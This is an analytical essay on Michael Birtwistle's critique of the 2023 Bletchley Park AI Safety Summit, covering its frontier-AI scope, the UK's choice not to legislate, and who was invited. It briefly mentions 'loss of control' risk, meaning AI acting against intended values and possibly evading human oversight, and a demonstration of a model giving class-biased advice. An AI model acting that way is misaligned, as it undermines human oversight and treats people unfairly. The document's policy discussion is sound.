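# Michael Birtwistle on the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

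## The summit and Birtwistle's part in the debate

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Allied codebreaking site near Milton Keynes during the Second World War. The summit brought together governments, AI companies, academics and a few civil society groups (charities, unions, rights groups and research bodies outside government and industry). On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI safety. Summits in Seoul and Paris followed.

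Michael Birtwistle, who works on law and policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, supported holding the summit but criticised the government's plan for it several times before it opened. He thought the agenda dwelt on models that nobody had yet built and paid too little attention to harm from AI systems already in use. He also wanted law to follow soon after whatever the companies promised there.

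### Birtwistle and his institute

Birtwistle is associate director for law and policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute. He held that post in autumn 2023 and still held it two years later, when he appeared before a parliamentary committee. His institute biography describes the job as exploring the legal, regulatory and other tools that could govern AI and data effectively, particularly in the UK and the EU. Earlier, he worked on civil justice at the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, and at NCVO, which represents voluntary organisations, on charities' role in delivering public services.

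Just before joining Ada, Birtwistle led the regulatory work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the government set up in 2018 to encourage responsible uses of AI in the public and private sectors. He advised on how government publications about AI governance should handle responsible innovation. He also worked on the CDEI's AI Barometer, an analysis of the opportunities, risks and governance problems of AI across different sectors. A speaker profile for AI Summit London, a commercial conference with no connection to Bletchley, calls him a lead author of the first edition. He had therefore advised on AI governance from the government's side before he began criticising its policy from outside. That experience shows in his objections, which concern regulators' powers, the timing of legislation and which systems a rule should cover.

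Birtwistle works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, established with eight partners in early 2018. Its stated mission is to ensure "that data and AI work for people and society". It says it thinks less about which technologies to build than about what sort of society to build, and it pays particular attention to who holds power over the technology and who benefits from it.

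The institute had mainstream backing from the start. Its founding partners included the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The government later chose the same four organisations to run its official pre-summit events. The institute also attended the summit at Bletchley, according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit*.

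### How the summit came about

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the idea of a British AI summit to a House of Lords committee that in 2018 proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The committee had the ethical use of AI in mind. It considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature", such as biased algorithms, weak privacy and the market power of a few large companies. Birtwistle's position in 2023 was much closer to the committee's than the government's was.

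The change came with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, a few weeks after Sunak became prime minister. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. On 30 May a second letter, one sentence long, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They also met Sunak that month and, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI.

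Sunak announced the summit in June. He said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", although his government had no plans to regulate AI developers.

The government also changed its vocabulary over the same months. Earlier in the year it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on very broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The taskforce's first purpose was largely economic, to give Britain its own AI capabilities and spread the use of reliable models. Sunak then shifted its focus to safety under a new head, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, and the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the time of the summit it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute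 in February 2025.

### What the government wanted from it

The term "frontier AI" set the summit's scope. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its official introduction to the event, applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The threshold therefore moves whenever a better model appears, and "exceed" includes systems that do not exist yet. The document also allowed for a small number of narrow systems, built for a single task, where their abilities might be dangerous.

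Within that boundary the government put two risks first. Misuse meant a bad actor using new AI capabilities in, for example, a biological or cyber attack, or to interfere with critical systems. Loss of control meant advanced systems acting against the values and intentions that people had wanted them to follow. The summit then had five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and of the need for action
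- a process for continued international collaboration on frontier safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do, and new standards
- a showcase of how safe development would allow people everywhere to use AI for good

None of these calls for a country to pass a law. The document welcomes voluntary measures by companies, but only "on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology develops. Birtwistle did not object to interim measures either, but he wanted to know what would follow them and when.

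The government acknowledged that AI was causing other problems, such as misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. It said that existing international bodies and each country's domestic policy were the best places to deal with them. For Britain, it pointed to the work it had announced in its white paper on AI regulation. A summit about frontier models was therefore a sensible division of labour if the white paper dealt properly with present-day harms, but otherwise no obvious part of British policy covered them.

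### A policy of not legislating yet

In its March 2023 white paper, the government proposed no new AI law. It kept to the approach British governments had followed for several years, which was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, and to leave the work to existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance. These regulators were to apply five principles (Byline Times, 2023). An AI system should be safe and hard to break or attack. Its makers and users should be as open about it, and as able to explain its results, as the situation requires. It should treat people fairly, and somebody should be accountable for what it does. People it affects should be able to challenge a decision and have it put right.

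ChatGPT had been released four months earlier, and the white paper acknowledged that foundation models might not fit this scheme. But it said that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on them, because this might stifle innovation and slow adoption.

Critics immediately said that principles without legal force would not do much. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the 2018 Lords committee, predicted "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators" and no regulation in areas that had no regulator. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute worked with the law firm AWO to test how the principles would work for the people affected in hypothetical but likely situations, including one in which an AI system manages shifts.

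The point about missing regulators is probably the most damaging one, because even a good fairness principle is of little use to a rejected job applicant if no regulator has the task of applying it. Two years later, Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain had no regulator in several areas where AI affects people heavily, including employment, recruitment, and large parts of the public sector such as benefits and tax administration (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025).

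Sunak restated the policy on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. He announced AISI, and the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) records him promising that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. He conceded that only the developers were testing frontier models and said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But his answer was "not to rush to regulate", and he asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

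### What Birtwistle said, and when

Birtwistle's known public statements from the period are these:

- **7 September 2023:** *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, an article for the institute's website, written with Matt Davies.
- **17 October 2023:** oral evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.
- **Before the summit, exact date unconfirmed:** a comment to Tech Monitor, a technology news site.
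- **Just before the summit, exact date unconfirmed:** an interview with the Guardian.
- **30 or 31 October 2023:** an interview with PoliticsHome, a Westminster news site.
- **Between 30 October and 1 November 2023:** a written statement for the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with experts' comments.

Davies and Birtwistle (2023) make the case most fully in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, but they wrote it together, so no sentence in it can be attributed to Birtwistle alone. The Lords hearing, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), was about language models in general, and Birtwistle shared the panel with witnesses from the Alan Turing Institute and techUK.

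The dates of the last two are inferred from their wording. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* mentions an open letter sent "on Monday" and a summit starting on Wednesday, so it must date from the Monday or Tuesday of that week. It also misspells his name as "Birtwhistle", so a search for the correct spelling can miss it. His statement in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* is undated, but it describes the government repeating its position on regulation "this week" as delegates gather at Bletchley. ExpertFile's *Expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated 1 November, includes another contributor's comment from the same collection.

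Everything on the list dates from before the summit or its opening day. No comment by Birtwistle on the outcome is known from the weeks after 2 November, though he may well have made one. The institute's response came from its interim director, Fran Bennett. In PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next*, Bennett said that effective governance "must be backed by legislation" and named two opportunities to legislate, the coming King's Speech and a data protection bill already before Parliament. This is consistent with what Birtwistle had been saying.

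Birtwistle supported the summit but criticised its design. He told PoliticsHome that it was a "major international opportunity to seek consensus" on how to govern AI, and complained that it was largely about models and capabilities that did not yet exist. He also wanted the government to recognise that international collaboration and a domestic policy agenda depend on each other.

Birtwistle answered Sunak most directly in his Science Media Centre statement. The summit was based on the assumption that AI would transform the economy and society. Birtwistle warned against taking "the hype" from industry and governments on trust, but argued that if ministers believed AI would be so transformative, they should start governing it now, as they govern other systems of similar consequence. He added that "we do not need better evidence to justify the regulation of AI", since more than a decade of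 research had already documented its effects and how to manage them.

Sunak and Birtwistle were partly addressing different questions. Sunak's was about frontier models, and Birtwistle granted that the exact capabilities of some newer models might not be fully understood. A decade of research on AI's effects is a strong reason to legislate on systems already in use, but it is much less help in deciding what a law on the next generation of models should forbid. Still, a law can require a company to test a model before release and disclose the results, even if nobody knows beforehand what the tests will find. Sunak's own remark about homework is a fair argument for such a law.

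## Should the summit have concentrated on frontier AI?

Birtwistle thought the summit covered too few kinds of harm and too few kinds of AI system. The government partly addressed the first complaint but conceded almost nothing on the second. He made the full argument with Matt Davies in September 2023, and his own remarks to the press were shorter and blunter.

### What counts as safety

Nobody had settled what "AI safety" meant in 2023, and Davies and Birtwistle wanted the government to choose a broad meaning. They sorted the harms from AI into four kinds:

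- accidental harm, where a system fails or does something unexpected, such as a self-driving car crashing or a recruitment tool discriminating
- misuse, such as using ChatGPT or an image generator to produce misinformation
- supply chain harm, which comes from making the system: poor treatment of workers, environmental damage, improper use of personal data or copyright material
- structural harm, where AI changes a whole market or political system, for example by concentrating economic power in a few companies or by spreading so much misinformation that democratic institutions suffer

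Davies and Birtwistle said that all four could reasonably fall under a global safety regime, and compared AI with medicines, air travel and food, where safety rules let people trust what they are buying or boarding. The comparison works best for accidental harm. But they also counted keeping food affordable as part of safety, and food inspectors don't control prices. Covering copyright, carbon emissions and monopoly along with bioweapons is a lot for one meeting, and it isn't clear that calling them all "safety" problems makes any of them easier to deal with.

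The UK Government's definition was nearly as broad. It described AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world, and it included psychological and economic harm. So the two sides largely agreed on what the term meant, but the government then limited the summit to frontier models and put misuse and loss of control first.

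Davies and Birtwistle objected that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international governance. They argued that effort would go to still speculative problems, despite strong evidence that some systems already reproduce harmful biases. Birtwistle made a similar complaint to PoliticsHome about the focus on models and capabilities that did not yet exist.

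That was only partly accurate. The official definition included models that matched the most advanced of the day, so GPT-4 was in scope. According to the roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants discussing misuse thought that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made it slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Birtwistle was right about loss of control. The roundtable on that subject concluded that current systems were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that would substantially evade human oversight.

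### The moving frontier

Davies and Birtwistle accepted "frontier AI" as convenient shorthand, and they welcomed public investment in understanding the newest models because companies disclosed so little about them. But they objected to building rules on the term. There was no agreed test for whether a model was at the frontier, and some people in the industry claimed that no model then in use qualified. Tech Monitor described frontier models as those larger or more powerful than anything currently available, which would have excluded GPT-4. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, later acknowledged to MPs that the definition had been contentious (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

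The frontier also moves as better models are released. If a law passed in late 2023 had required safety tests for any model that matched or exceeded the most advanced one available at any given time, it would have covered GPT-4 at first but stopped applying to it once clearly better models came out. GPT-4 could still have done everything it did before, and more people might by then have been using it. Dr Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, generally defended the summit's scope, but she warned in her comments for the Science Media Centre that restrictions on a capable model might relax as soon as an appreciably more advanced one appeared. For that reason, she regretted the government's switch from "foundation models" to "frontier models".

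Legislators can avoid the problem by writing a fixed threshold into the law, though somebody then has to keep it up to date. The argument is also much weaker against a summit than against a statute. Bletchley was a discussion of what might be coming, and the subject of such a discussion can reasonably change with the technology.

The argument about context is stronger. Davies and Birtwistle, drawing on their institute's research, said that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, not just on its technical ability. A system far behind the frontier can do unexpected damage in a new setting, particularly if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people it will affect.

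### A tool that sifts job applications

An employer that receives thousands of applications might buy a tool to score them. The developer has trained the tool on records of people the employer hired. If managers mostly hired men, the tool can learn to mark down details that are more common on women's CVs, such as a career break, even if it never sees the applicant's sex. Women who would have done the job well do not get an interview and don't know why, and the employer may not know either.

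The summit had no reason to discuss this tool under a frontier-only remit, because the tool does one task and is far less capable than ChatGPT. The government had included a few narrow systems, but only those with potentially dangerous abilities, and scoring CVs is not such an ability. The government would have referred the problem to domestic policy, where no regulator covered recruitment. A rejected applicant could still rely on general equality and data protection law, but only if she found out what had happened. The government's position had changed little by March 2026, when Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the Lords, pointed to guidance on responsible AI in recruitment and to those same laws, according to Parallel Parliament's *Recruitment* (2026).

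Under the broad definition, the tool is in scope because it causes accidental harm. Under the measures Davies and Birtwistle wanted, someone would have to check before the tool went on sale whether it scored equally good male and female applicants differently. The developer and the employer would share responsibility for the result. The employer would also need to test the tool on its own applicants, because a tool that is fair for one job may not be fair for another.

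Still, an international summit is an odd place to arrange any of this. Regulating a simple CV tool that a British company uses on British applicants is a job for Parliament, much as the government said. In its 2023 form, the example is a stronger criticism of the government's domestic policy than of its summit agenda.

Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that every business could now get off-the-shelf tools to scan CVs, often built on a large language model. If that model tends to discriminate, he said, the tendency passes to everything other companies build on it, and the employers using those tools cannot audit the model for it. In that case, the discrimination starts with the developer of a general-purpose model, quite possibly a foreign company that a British employment regulator would struggle to reach. This is a better reason for international attention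 to bias than any in the 2023 article.

### The case for a narrow agenda

Clifford explained the government's sense of urgency to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, a week after the summit opened. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment produced more capable models, he said, but nobody, including their makers, could predict what a new model would be able to do in a particular field. Developers would then, by default, release it to a very broad range of people, some of them hostile.

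A government that waited for evidence of harm might therefore get it only after the model was in general use. Wheeler similarly said that harms on the scale the summit was considering could not be addressed after they had occurred. An employer can withdraw a biased CV tool and compensate the people it rejected, late and imperfectly, but nobody can undo an attack with a biological weapon. This is a good reason to start work early on the extreme risks, even if they are less certain.

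The government also argued that other bodies were already working on bias, misinformation and automation, naming the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the G7's Hiroshima process. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave this some support. It noted that the existing forums mostly dealt with other aspects of AI governance or consisted of advanced economies. Nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia and Nigeria, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or GPAI, so the summit could bring new countries into a discussion of frontier risks. But this also supports Birtwistle's case a little, since nearly all of those nine had no seat in the bodies to which the government was leaving the other issues.

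Wheeler thought the government had chosen well. She thought two days could not cover every safety issue, and that the programme drew attention to problems that had emerged suddenly after relative neglect and needed coordinated international action. She had an interest in one of them, biosecurity, which she was working on with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. She also said that AI was already causing widespread harm and that efforts to redress it had fallen short.

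Birtwistle never asked the government to drop the frontier risks. He and Davies wrote that the choice "need not be a zero-sum game", because any credible safety regime would need pre-release testing, accountability for the main companies in the supply chain, and public involvement in decisions. Birtwistle told Tech Monitor that pre-release testing could help with hypothetical risks "while also keeping people safe in the here-and-now".

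This is true of legal powers but less true of tests. A regulator that can demand access to a model and delay its release can use those powers whether the model poses a bioweapons risk or discriminates. But testing whether a model helps somebody make a pathogen takes biologists and sometimes secret intelligence, while testing whether a hiring tool is fair takes employment data and knowledge of the job. It follows from Birtwistle's argument about context that no test of a general model before release can find all the bias that will appear once employers use it. Staff, money and time on a two-day agenda are also limited, so the two concerns would compete to some extent even under a government that cared about both.

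### Whether the scope had widened

In the week of the summit, Birtwistle told PoliticsHome that the government had at first defined the summit "pretty narrowly", around existential risk and biosecurity. He said that after feedback over the summer, it had extended the agenda to risks such as misinformation on a scale that might affect democratic institutions. Earlier, he had told Tech Monitor that the remit had narrowed to frontier AI alone. The two statements are compatible, because the government could include more kinds of harm while still limiting the summit to frontier AI.

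The summit did more or less concentrate on frontier AI. On 25 October, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* promised discussion of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety. The government's discussion paper for the summit had a section on bias and fairness alongside its sections on misuse and loss of control. On 1 November, four of the eight roundtables dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society. The government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* listed bias and election disruption among the topics for the last of these.

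Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the fourth roundtable. Its published summary describes the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It also calls for evaluations that recognise the real-world context in which people use a model. Davies and Birtwistle had asked for something very similar in September.

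So Birtwistle's remark about widening and his complaint about frontier AI were both correct. The fourth roundtable was still about frontier models and did not cover a simple CV tool. According to the UK government's statement as chair of the summit, participants regarded misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. However, *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes a polite but fundamental disagreement among participants at Bletchley over what the challenges were.

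Clifford conceded more to the MPs than the official papers had. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked him whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, and he said he thought it was. He also described a demonstration by the new AI Safety Institute at one of the roundtables, in which researchers changed the cues about a user's social class and the model gave less ambitious advice when the user appeared to be working class. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant beside him, said the split between groups worried about present-day risks and groups worried about existential ones was "massively oversold".

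Both men had helped to run the event and were defending it, but the demonstration did take place, so the summit did not ignore bias. Clifford also admitted that the summit had focused particularly on catastrophic risk, and that governments would keep arguing over whether bias and discrimination count as safety issues.

### What happened afterwards

At least one of the capabilities that did not exist in 2023 arrived within two and a half years. Because its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic restricted it in April 2026 to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. The following month, Olson (2026) reported in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give US officials early access to new models for national security testing.

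In 2023 the government gave cyberattacks as one of its main examples of misuse, although participants at its own roundtable thought the best models made them only slightly easier. The organisers were right to prepare for a capability that nobody could yet demonstrate. This counts against the parts of Birtwistle's case that relied on the risks being hypothetical. He had already changed his position somewhat by October 2025, when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that some extreme risks were plausible and potentially high in impact, and that it was sensible to anticipate them. But Mythos does not show that the government had to neglect present-day harms to prepare.

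By then ministers had narrowed the government's own testing. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Birtwistle was "deeply concerned". He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

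Kyle gave the government's reasons in a statement on 24 February, which appears in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on deciding what counted as bias. The department dealt with discrimination elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge scheme and its work on AI assurance, which involves checking that systems are trustworthy. The institute would also gain a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, so its new remit covered present-day harms as well as future ones.

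The word "always" is hard to accept, because Sunak had promised that the institute would examine social harms such as bias. The promise also appears in UK Parliament's record of the government's statement after the summit, and the institute had given a demonstration of class bias at Bletchley. Kyle argued more convincingly that a team of security specialists need not be the one that works on discrimination. This is the same division of labour as in 2023, and it depends on somebody else having the powers to work on discrimination.

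In 2023 the government justified a frontier-only summit by saying that domestic policy would handle the rest. Birtwistle's evidence in October 2025 suggests that this had not happened. He told the committee that the government had described its promised AI bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. If he was right, the government's main plan for domestic legislation had the same limit as the summit.

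The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after ten oral hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The harms it describes include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee found the law patchy and confused, with no single body coordinating regulation. It also found that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

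Birtwistle was a witness at the committee's first hearing, and a committee on human rights was likely to concentrate on harms of this kind. It did not try to rank them against cyberattacks or bioweapons. Its findings are better evidence on the narrower question of British policy, which nearly three years after the summit had largely not dealt with the problems left to it.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a law that would put duties on companies at every stage of the supply chain, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and would require prior approval for some high-risk uses. Such a law could cover the CV tool whether or not it ran on a frontier model.

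## Who was invited and who was left out

In September 2023, weeks before the government published its guest list, Davies and Birtwistle argued that the harms a summit puts first depend partly on who is there to raise them. They contrasted governing AI with breaking the Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park, a technical problem that the wartime government could solve by backing very good cryptographers. They thought governing AI was both a technical and a social problem, and that governments could not do it properly without the people the technology affects most.

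### The argument for including affected people

Davies and Birtwistle gave two examples of how AI harms some groups more than others. Deepfake pornography, which uses AI to put a real person into a fake sexual image or video, overwhelmingly hurts women. Bad working conditions in the AI supply chain, such as very low pay for labelling training data, mostly affect low-income workers in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Ministers, chief executives and computer scientists could discuss AI safety for two days without having much experience of either harm.

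The importance of a harm depends on the answer to "safety for whom, and from what?" Davies and Birtwistle feared that governments that did not ask this question might overlook a harm altogether or choose a remedy that did unacceptable harm to somebody else. For example, a company could clean up its image generator by paying people very little to look through abusive pictures all day, which would protect others from such images but harm the workers.

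The two authors wanted trade unions, consumer groups and organisations representing marginalised people to take part in the summit, particularly organisations from the Global South. They also wanted them in any international institution or treaty process that followed, possibly with a formal role in setting or scrutinising policy. They said there were precedents for this, but admitted that many people thought the existing arrangements gave civil society too little power or had not achieved much, which weakens the proposal somewhat.

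Organisations that speak for affected people are also not always accountable to them. A union's members can replace its leaders, but a research institute has no such members, however carefully it surveys public opinion.

### Who was on the list

In early October Matt Clifford announced that about 100 people would attend. DIGIT quoted his post, in which he divided the places roughly between cabinet ministers, chief executives of frontier AI companies, academics and representatives of international civil society. He added that this meant "very tough choices about invitations".

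The official list, which the UK Government last updated on 31 October, names organisations, not people. Apart from the British hosts, it has 27 governments, seven multilateral organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO, 40 industry bodies, and 46 bodies under the heading "academia and civil society".

That last figure makes civil society look better represented than it was. At least 17 of the 46 were universities or parts of universities, and another was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder that Clifford chaired. There was no trade union or consumer group. Only two of the 46 were based in Africa or Latin America: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body, and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina.

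Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* reported complaints from executives at medium-sized technology companies that they had no way to take part.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was on the list, and Francine (Fran) Bennett represented it. *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, names her as an attendee, as does her biography on the British Library's *Francine Bennett* page. No known source places Birtwistle at Bletchley. In January 2024 the government told Parliament it would publish a more detailed list in due course.

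Birtwistle's own employer, a research institute in London, had a place at the summit he criticised. His criticism was still consistent, because he and Davies had asked for other kinds of groups to be included, namely unions, consumer groups and organisations from the Global South.

The second day was much more exclusive. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had a separate invitation list. In one session, ministers from all 28 countries continued the previous day's discussions at "country-only level". In the other, Sunak met a smaller group of like-minded governments and nine AI developers to discuss safety testing. Civil society must have had only a small part in these sessions. Axios described Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute in New York, as one of three civil society representatives "at the summit table". The official list has many more,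 so the figure may refer to one of the smaller sessions.

### The open letter and the communique

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Three groups coordinated it: the TUC, a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Consumers International and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

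The signatories complained that the summit was "a closed door event" that had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Their examples included workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers whom lenders had unfairly profiled by postcode. They wanted such people to have an "equal seat at the table" at Bletchley and in the work that followed.

The letter's signatories described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", which was accurate. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the letter and were on the guest list, so civil society was not completely excluded. The TUC and Computer Weekly did not name the Ada Lovelace Institute among the signatories, but neither listed them all, so it is unclear whether the institute signed.

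The institute certainly signed the second protest, which came from inside the summit. On 1 November, twelve of the civil society participants issued a joint communique, mainly to demand binding regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) lists seven organisations:

- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the AI Now Institute
- the Algorithmic Justice League
- the Center for Democracy & Technology
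- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- RealML
- Responsible AI UK

The other five signatories were individual experts: Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake. Birtwistle was not one of them.

The twelve wrote that the organisers had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI. They said their own views were those "of a limited few" and could not replace the views of the many communities that AI affects. They asked governments to include more people, especially from outside the Global North. They also objected to treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on AI's risks, because this would concentrate power further and lead to unsuitable rules.

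All twelve were based in Britain or the United States, which itself illustrated the lack of representation they were complaining about. They included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works mostly on extreme risks, so the concern about representation extended beyond people who thought the summit had the wrong subject.

### Consultation outside Bletchley

The government's main answer was that it had listened to many more people than it could invite. According to its summary of pre-summit engagement, hundreds of people and organisations took part in 24 events, and ministers attended most of them. Its partners in this work were the Founders Forum (a network of entrepreneurs), the British Standards Institution and the four organisations that had also helped to found the Ada Lovelace Institute. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also hosted a roundtable with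 civil society groups, according to the government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

Participants raised many of the critics' concerns with officials. They broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda, but also brought up bias, job losses and harms unrelated to frontier AI. Some called for a "socio-technical" approach and more engagement with citizens, much as Davies and Birtwistle had.

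The government had set the summit's five objectives before it began collecting these views, and it published the summary the day before the summit opened. The consultation could therefore inform the discussions but not the choice of objectives. None of the six partners was a union or a consumer group.

A separate series of events, the AI Fringe, ran from 30 October to 3 November, mostly at the British Library in London. The government did not organise it, but Donelan gave the opening speech and Clifford joined a panel on the last day. The Ada Lovelace Institute was on the editorial team of the AI Fringe's report on the week, along with Connected by Data, Responsible AI UK, the AI company Faculty and the consultancy Milltown Partners. Bennett gave a talk on how to define AI safety the day before she went to Bletchley.

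Connected by Data also brought together 11 members of the public as a People's Panel on AI. They attended events at the Fringe, discussed what they had heard and made seven recommendations, including one for a system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions. The government had no duty to respond. Eleven people is a very small sample of Britain, let alone the world, but the panel was probably the closest anyone came that week to what Davies and Birtwistle had in mind, because its members spoke for themselves rather than through an organisation.

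### The case for a small summit

Dr Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, told the Science Media Centre that the organisers had "wisely limited" the numbers to keep the conversation productive. Clifford said that Bletchley Park is a small venue and that he wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

This is a good reason for leaving most people out, but it does not explain who was invited. The list already had 120 organisations and governments besides the hosts. Adding the International Trade Union Confederation and Consumers International would hardly have made the meeting unmanageable. The organisers could also have given them two of the 17 or so university places.

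Emran Mian defended the selection, telling MPs that the civil society groups on the list did not all belong to one camp. He was right. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, attended alongside the Centre for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The government had found a reasonable balance between experts who disagreed about the risks, but the open letter's signatories were asking for a place for people with direct experience of those risks.

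Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, asked in his Blavatnik School of Government commentary whether the right people had been there. He answered, in part, "Of course not", because the discussion needed to involve far more than 100 or so people. But he thought the range of expert views was wide and the gender balance far better than at most technology events. He gave Sunak most credit for inviting China, arguing that no set of rules could properly be called global without its signature.

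China's presence made the summit more representative of the countries that build advanced AI, and Clifford pointed out that the 28 countries together accounted for most of the world's population and economic output. But a government is a poor substitute for the people its systems affect. Martin mentioned the "horrific misuse of surveillance technology" in China, and nobody would expect Chinese officials to speak for the people under surveillance. He also expected countries such as Nigeria, Brazil and India to demand a greater say in a discussion that risked looking Anglo-American.

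### Would other guests have changed the outcome?

There is only indirect evidence of how a different guest list would have changed the summit, but some of it favours Davies and Birtwistle. Neither of their examples, deepfake pornography and the treatment of low-paid workers in the supply chain, appears in the UK government's summaries of the eight roundtables. The summaries are short and may leave out a good deal, but the omission is what one would expect if absent groups get overlooked. Schaake's roundtable also called on governments to include a wide cross-section of citizens, for example on advisory boards.

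Yet the roundtable on the role of scientists, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, reached a similar conclusion about hearing from the public. Clifford said that the place of the Global South had also come up a lot. The group was fairly narrow, but it did at least notice who was missing. The civil society groups that attended were dissatisfied enough to issue a protest on the first day, so being there evidently did not give them much influence.

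Timing probably explains why. Connected by Data ran a workshop on an alternative agenda the day before the summit. One of its starting assumptions, according to *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023), was that important work to align the participants happens before a summit begins. That fits Bletchley. Clifford and his fellow representative, Jonathan Black, began talks with governments and leading AI companies in early September, and the countries published their agreed declaration on the first day, so an extra guest arriving that morning could not have changed the text.

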